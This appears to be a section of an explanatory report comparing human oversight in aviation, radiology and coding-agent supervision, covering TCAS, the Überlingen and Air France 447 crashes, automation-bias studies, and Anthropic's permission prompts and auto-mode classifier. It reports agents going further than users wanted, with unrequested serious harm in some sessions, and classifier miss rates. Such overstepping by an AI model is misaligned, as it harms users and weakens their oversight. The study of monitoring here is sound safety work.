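Drivers usually have seconds to deal with an emergency and no special training for it. Pilots, doctors and people who supervise software agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer) often have more time, more training or both. Comparing them with drivers helps show which problems come from haste or inexperience and which would arise anyway.

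| Field | Time available | Training | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 15 to 35 seconds to avoid a collision, sometimes minutes for other faults | Years, with regular simulator practice | A sudden, rare event, usually with alarms |
| Hospitals | Often minutes per scan | Years, but little of it with AI | A confident wrong answer about one patient |
| Software agents | No fixed limit, because the agent waits for an answer | Often none in supervising agents | One harmful command among hundreds of harmless ones |

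### How TCAS moves from a warning to an instruction

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and estimates how long remains before the closest approach:

time left = distance between the aircraft ÷ speed at which they are closing

TCAS issues a traffic advisory 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. The pilots hear "Traffic, traffic" and see the other aircraft marked on a display. According to training slides from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, pilots should look for the aircraft and prepare, but should not manoeuvre. If the danger persists, TCAS issues a resolution advisory 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, with an instruction such as "Climb" or "Descend". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by data link so that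 one crew climbs and the other descends.

The traffic advisory does much the same job as the monitoring request that Lu and colleagues tested in cars.

According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic agency, pilots must follow a resolution advisory at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must follow it even if they think they can see the other aircraft and judge that it will miss them, because they may be looking at the wrong one. They can't use the cockpit display to confirm which aircraft it is, because the direction it shows can be off by up to 30 degrees.

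Such strict obedience makes sense only if the system is much better than people at this one task. In its booklet on TCAS, the FAA reports safety studies which found that the system would cause some near-collisions but reduce the total to less than a tenth of the number without it. No carmaker has comparable evidence that drivers would be safer obeying an instruction to steer left.

The wording of the instruction matters even for trained crews. Pilots who heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" sometimes climbed or descended faster when they should have done so more slowly, so designers replaced the instruction with "Level off, level off".

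### The Überlingen collision

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had TCAS. The times below come mainly from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, and partly from Aviation Safety Network.

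| Seconds before impact | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | | Controller tells the crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS: "Descend"; the crew obeys | TCAS: "Climb"; the crew keeps descending |
| 29 | | Controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS: "Increase descent" | |
| 13 | Crew reports a TCAS descent to the controller | |
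| 8 | | TCAS: "Increase climb" |

The controller noticed the conflict too late. He was working alone while a colleague rested, a night-time practice that the air navigation company had tolerated for years. But the Tupolev crew had some reason to obey him, because he had radar, spoke first and then repeated the instruction. EUROCONTROL warns that pilots may assume a controller knows what TCAS has advised, although controllers can't be expected to know until a pilot reports it.

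The danger came from the two crews obeying different sources. If both had obeyed the same one, whichever it was, they might well have avoided the collision. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev could have descended beneath it, and if both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended. A fixed rule about which source to obey can therefore be safer than letting each crew choose the one it finds more convincing.

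At the time, no international standard covered conflicts between TCAS and a controller's instructions, though proposed training objectives called for pilots to follow TCAS, according to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008). DW reported that after the collision, European officials insisted pilots had to obey TCAS, while Russian officials said crews were expected to consider both sources and decide for themselves.

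The International Civil Aviation Organization made the rule explicit in 2003. A pilot who gets an instruction from a controller that contradicts TCAS now replies "Unable, TCAS RA", and the controller must then not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the conflict is over. Engineers also changed the TCAS software so that it could reverse its instructions in more situations where one aircraft had gone the wrong way. Some pilots still ignore an advisory or do the opposite, which EUROCONTROL says can be more dangerous than flying without TCAS.

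Designers of autonomous cars could also settle in advance whether the car or its remote assistant prevails when they disagree, but they can't simply give the car priority because TCAS has it. TCAS has priority because it has fresher information about a narrow question and because the other aircraft is acting on the matching instruction. Neither reason applies when a car requests a remote assistant's help to determine whether a school bus has its lights on.

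### Air France 447

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had far more time to respond than the crews at Überlingen, but much less guidance. On June 1, 2009, their Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes used to measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against a stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.

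The cockpit screen listed these changes but did not plainly identify what had failed. In its 2012 report, the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, found that the crew got no message that the airspeed readings disagreed. The pilots had to infer the cause from a list of its effects. An "Airspeed unreliable" message would have pointed them to a drill they were supposed to know, which starts by holding a safe combination of pitch and engine power.

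Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute, but the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The stall warning's design inadvertently made things worse. The warning sounded continuously for nearly a minute, then stopped when the aircraft became so slow that the software rejected the airspeed readings as invalid. This silence was falsely reassuring. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed, making the correct action seem wrong.

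A clearer message might not have saved the flight. The pilots had not practised handling this failure at high altitude, and the investigators found that they never recognised the stall. Extra time helps only if the person can use it to find out what is wrong, and these pilots did not, although they had many times longer than Gold and colleagues gave their drivers.

### Radiologists and an AI's probabilities

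Radiologists have years of training and can look at a scan twice, so they should be well placed to use a probability estimate from an AI. Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). About 180 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from past patients, sometimes with an AI's probability for each possible finding and sometimes without. The researchers also varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history.

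The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Seeing the clinical history improved their diagnoses on average, but seeing the AI's probabilities did not. The probabilities tended to help when they were close to 0% or 100%, but they made radiologists less accurate when the AI was unsure.

Agarwal and colleagues compared these judgements with Bayes' rule and found large departures from it. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they also double counted what they and the AI had both seen in the image. A simple version of the first mistake puts a weight, w, on the AI's likelihood ratio:

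posterior odds = own odds × (likelihood ratio of the AI's output)ʷ

Bayes' rule requires w to be 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, and the AI's output adds new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. The correct posterior is 69%. With a w of 0.5, the radiologist would arrive at only 43%. (The numbers are invented to show the effect.)

The researchers conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, a hospital should assign most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist who sees the AI's answer. For example, the AI could handle the X-rays for which its confidence is high, while radiologists read the rest without seeing its probabilities.

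If cases were divided this way, nobody would check the AI when it was confidently wrong. In a car, the same division would mean that the person isn't asked to step in when the software fails without noticing. A hospital can reduce this risk by auditing a sample of the AI's cases later, but that would work poorly on a motorway, where a failure can cause a crash before anyone reviews it.

### When the suggestion is wrong

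Radiologists gave the AI too little weight in that experiment, but they can also give it too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of its suggestions wrong.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
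|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mislabelled mammograms wrong. The two studies can be reconciled because Agarwal's radiologists saw a probability for each finding, whereas Dratsch's saw a single suggested category, which is easier to accept without further thought.

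AI predictions influenced nurses just as strongly in an experiment described in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*. The nurses rated their worry about intensive-care patients from 1 to 10. With the AI's most accurate predictions, they distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than without AI. With its most misleading predictions, they did 96% to 120% worse. If every prediction were at one of these extremes, the AI would do more harm than good once slightly more than a third were misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, so an explanation may not prevent this error in hospitals, as in cars.

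### Screening trials from 2025 and 2026

Wrong suggestions are much rarer in real screening than in these experiments, and the larger trials are more encouraging. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard mammography screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each scan's risk, marked suspicious areas, and sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two.

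In results published in 2025, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, with 44% less reading work in the AI group. Follow-up results in 2026 addressed the concern that the AI arrangement might miss dangerous cancers. Between screenings, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group were diagnosed with cancer, compared with 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result was good evidence that the AI arrangement was no worse.

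MASAI partly supports Agarwal's idea of dividing cases, because the AI determined how much human attention each scan got. It also counts against the stronger claim that people should rarely see the AI's answer, since the radiologists saw its marks and the arrangement still worked well. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from dividing the cases and how much came from showing the marks.

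PRAIM, a German study published in 2025, covered more than 460,000 women and included a design closer to the one suggested earlier for remote agents. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software prompted a second look. These alerts appeared on 3,959 scans and led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 20 alerts, but a second look takes very little effort. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the study's overall comparison is weaker evidence than MASAI's.

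Long-term use could still weaken the skills that make a person useful. A 2025 study at four Polish centres examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The patients or workload may also have changed, so the study does not prove that AI caused the decline, but Bainbridge would have predicted it. An individual doctor could not easily notice a drop of this size. Gaube and colleagues recommend that someone separately monitor results over many cases to detect such problems.

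### Asking permission for every command

A coding agent edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. The standard safeguard is a permission request, which shows the user the next command and waits for approval. In principle this is ideal for human supervision, because the user has time to think before each command runs.

People nearly always approve a coding agent's requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93% for Claude Code, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. These rates don't prove carelessness, because even a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

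Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a separate AI model that checks each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

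| | Tester rejected it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were less likely to catch the dangerous commands it missed. Requiring both the testers and the classifier to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

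The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and nobody had told them the study was about dangerous commands. A professional protecting a company's database would probably do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Still, time pressure is unlikely to explain the result. Like the Volvo drivers who hit an obstacle in plain view, the testers seem to have come to expect safety after a long run of safe moments.

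Users do scrutinise some requests, rejecting 39% of the agent's proposed plans compared with 3% of individual commands. Many of the plan rejections may be about taste rather than danger, but they show that people consider a question when it involves a meaningful decision. Many users also avoid command requests altogether, and 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, users give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience but don't intervene much more often.

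### Asking only before critical actions

In 2022, Yitzhak Spielberg and Amos Azaria proposed that an agent should ask permission only before critical actions, meaning those that could do harm. A model would estimate how critical each action is, and the operator's answers would help the agent improve. The operator could do other work between requests.

The reasoning resembles the rule for when a driver should intervene. If p is the chance that an action is harmful, M the harm it would do, r the chance that the person would catch it, and A the cost of interrupting them, asking is worthwhile when

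p × r × M > A

If r is 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, p must be about seven times as high to justify a question as it would need to be if the person caught everything. If r is 5%, p must be 20 times as high. Asking fewer questions might also raise r, because each one would be more likely to matter.

Anthropic's auto mode applies a similar idea on a large scale. It became the default for new sessions on several of the company's plans in August 2026. Routine actions such as reading a file go ahead, and a classifier checks riskier ones. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three commands in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

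Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, a person asked only about blocked actions would face a real danger about once in six questions, rather than once in 1,000 if asked about every action, which would make it much easier to stay alert.

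The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the explanations can't sway it towards a bad decision. This is a sensible way to make the second check more independent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the user as having agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

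Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Setting the rules before the agent acts

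In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose that the person do most of their work before the agent starts. They argue that approving each action defeats the purpose of an agent, while reviewing only broad patterns can reveal harm too late. Under their proposal, the person writes an agenda of rules, values and limits, along with conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards, the person inspects what happened and revises the agenda.

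One example is an agent that handles a research leader's email. It could schedule meetings and decline minor requests by itself, but the agenda might require it to ask before replying to a journalist or mentioning unpublished work. The leader avoids hundreds of hurried decisions by making a few considered ones in advance.

Self-driving cars already use a version of this approach. Their operational design domain sets limits in advance, and under certain conditions they involve a person through a takeover request or a call for remote advice. As with cars, whoever writes the agenda may leave something out, and the agent may misread a rule or fail to recognise that a stopping condition applies. Baum and colleagues discuss such failures, along with failures to follow the agenda and to inspect the results properly. Their argument is philosophical, so it offers no evidence that people write good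 agendas. But Anthropic's figures on plans give some reason to think that people examine a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

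Baum and colleagues argue that setting rules in advance can count as oversight under Article 14. That seems reasonable if someone can still intervene while the system runs, because Article 14 requires a way to stop it.

EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone this duty, which was due to apply from August 2 that year. It will now apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Of the fields in this section, Article 14 matters most for hospitals. It does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety rules, and an ordinary coding agent would not usually count as high-risk.

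The article names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, especially when it gives recommendations. The Volvo track test and Bahner's plant experiment suggest that awareness is a weak remedy. A provider could satisfy the wording with a paragraph in a manual, which is the sort of reassurance that Green criticised. Practice cases with deliberately wrong suggestions would serve the article's purpose better.

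For some systems that identify people from biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.
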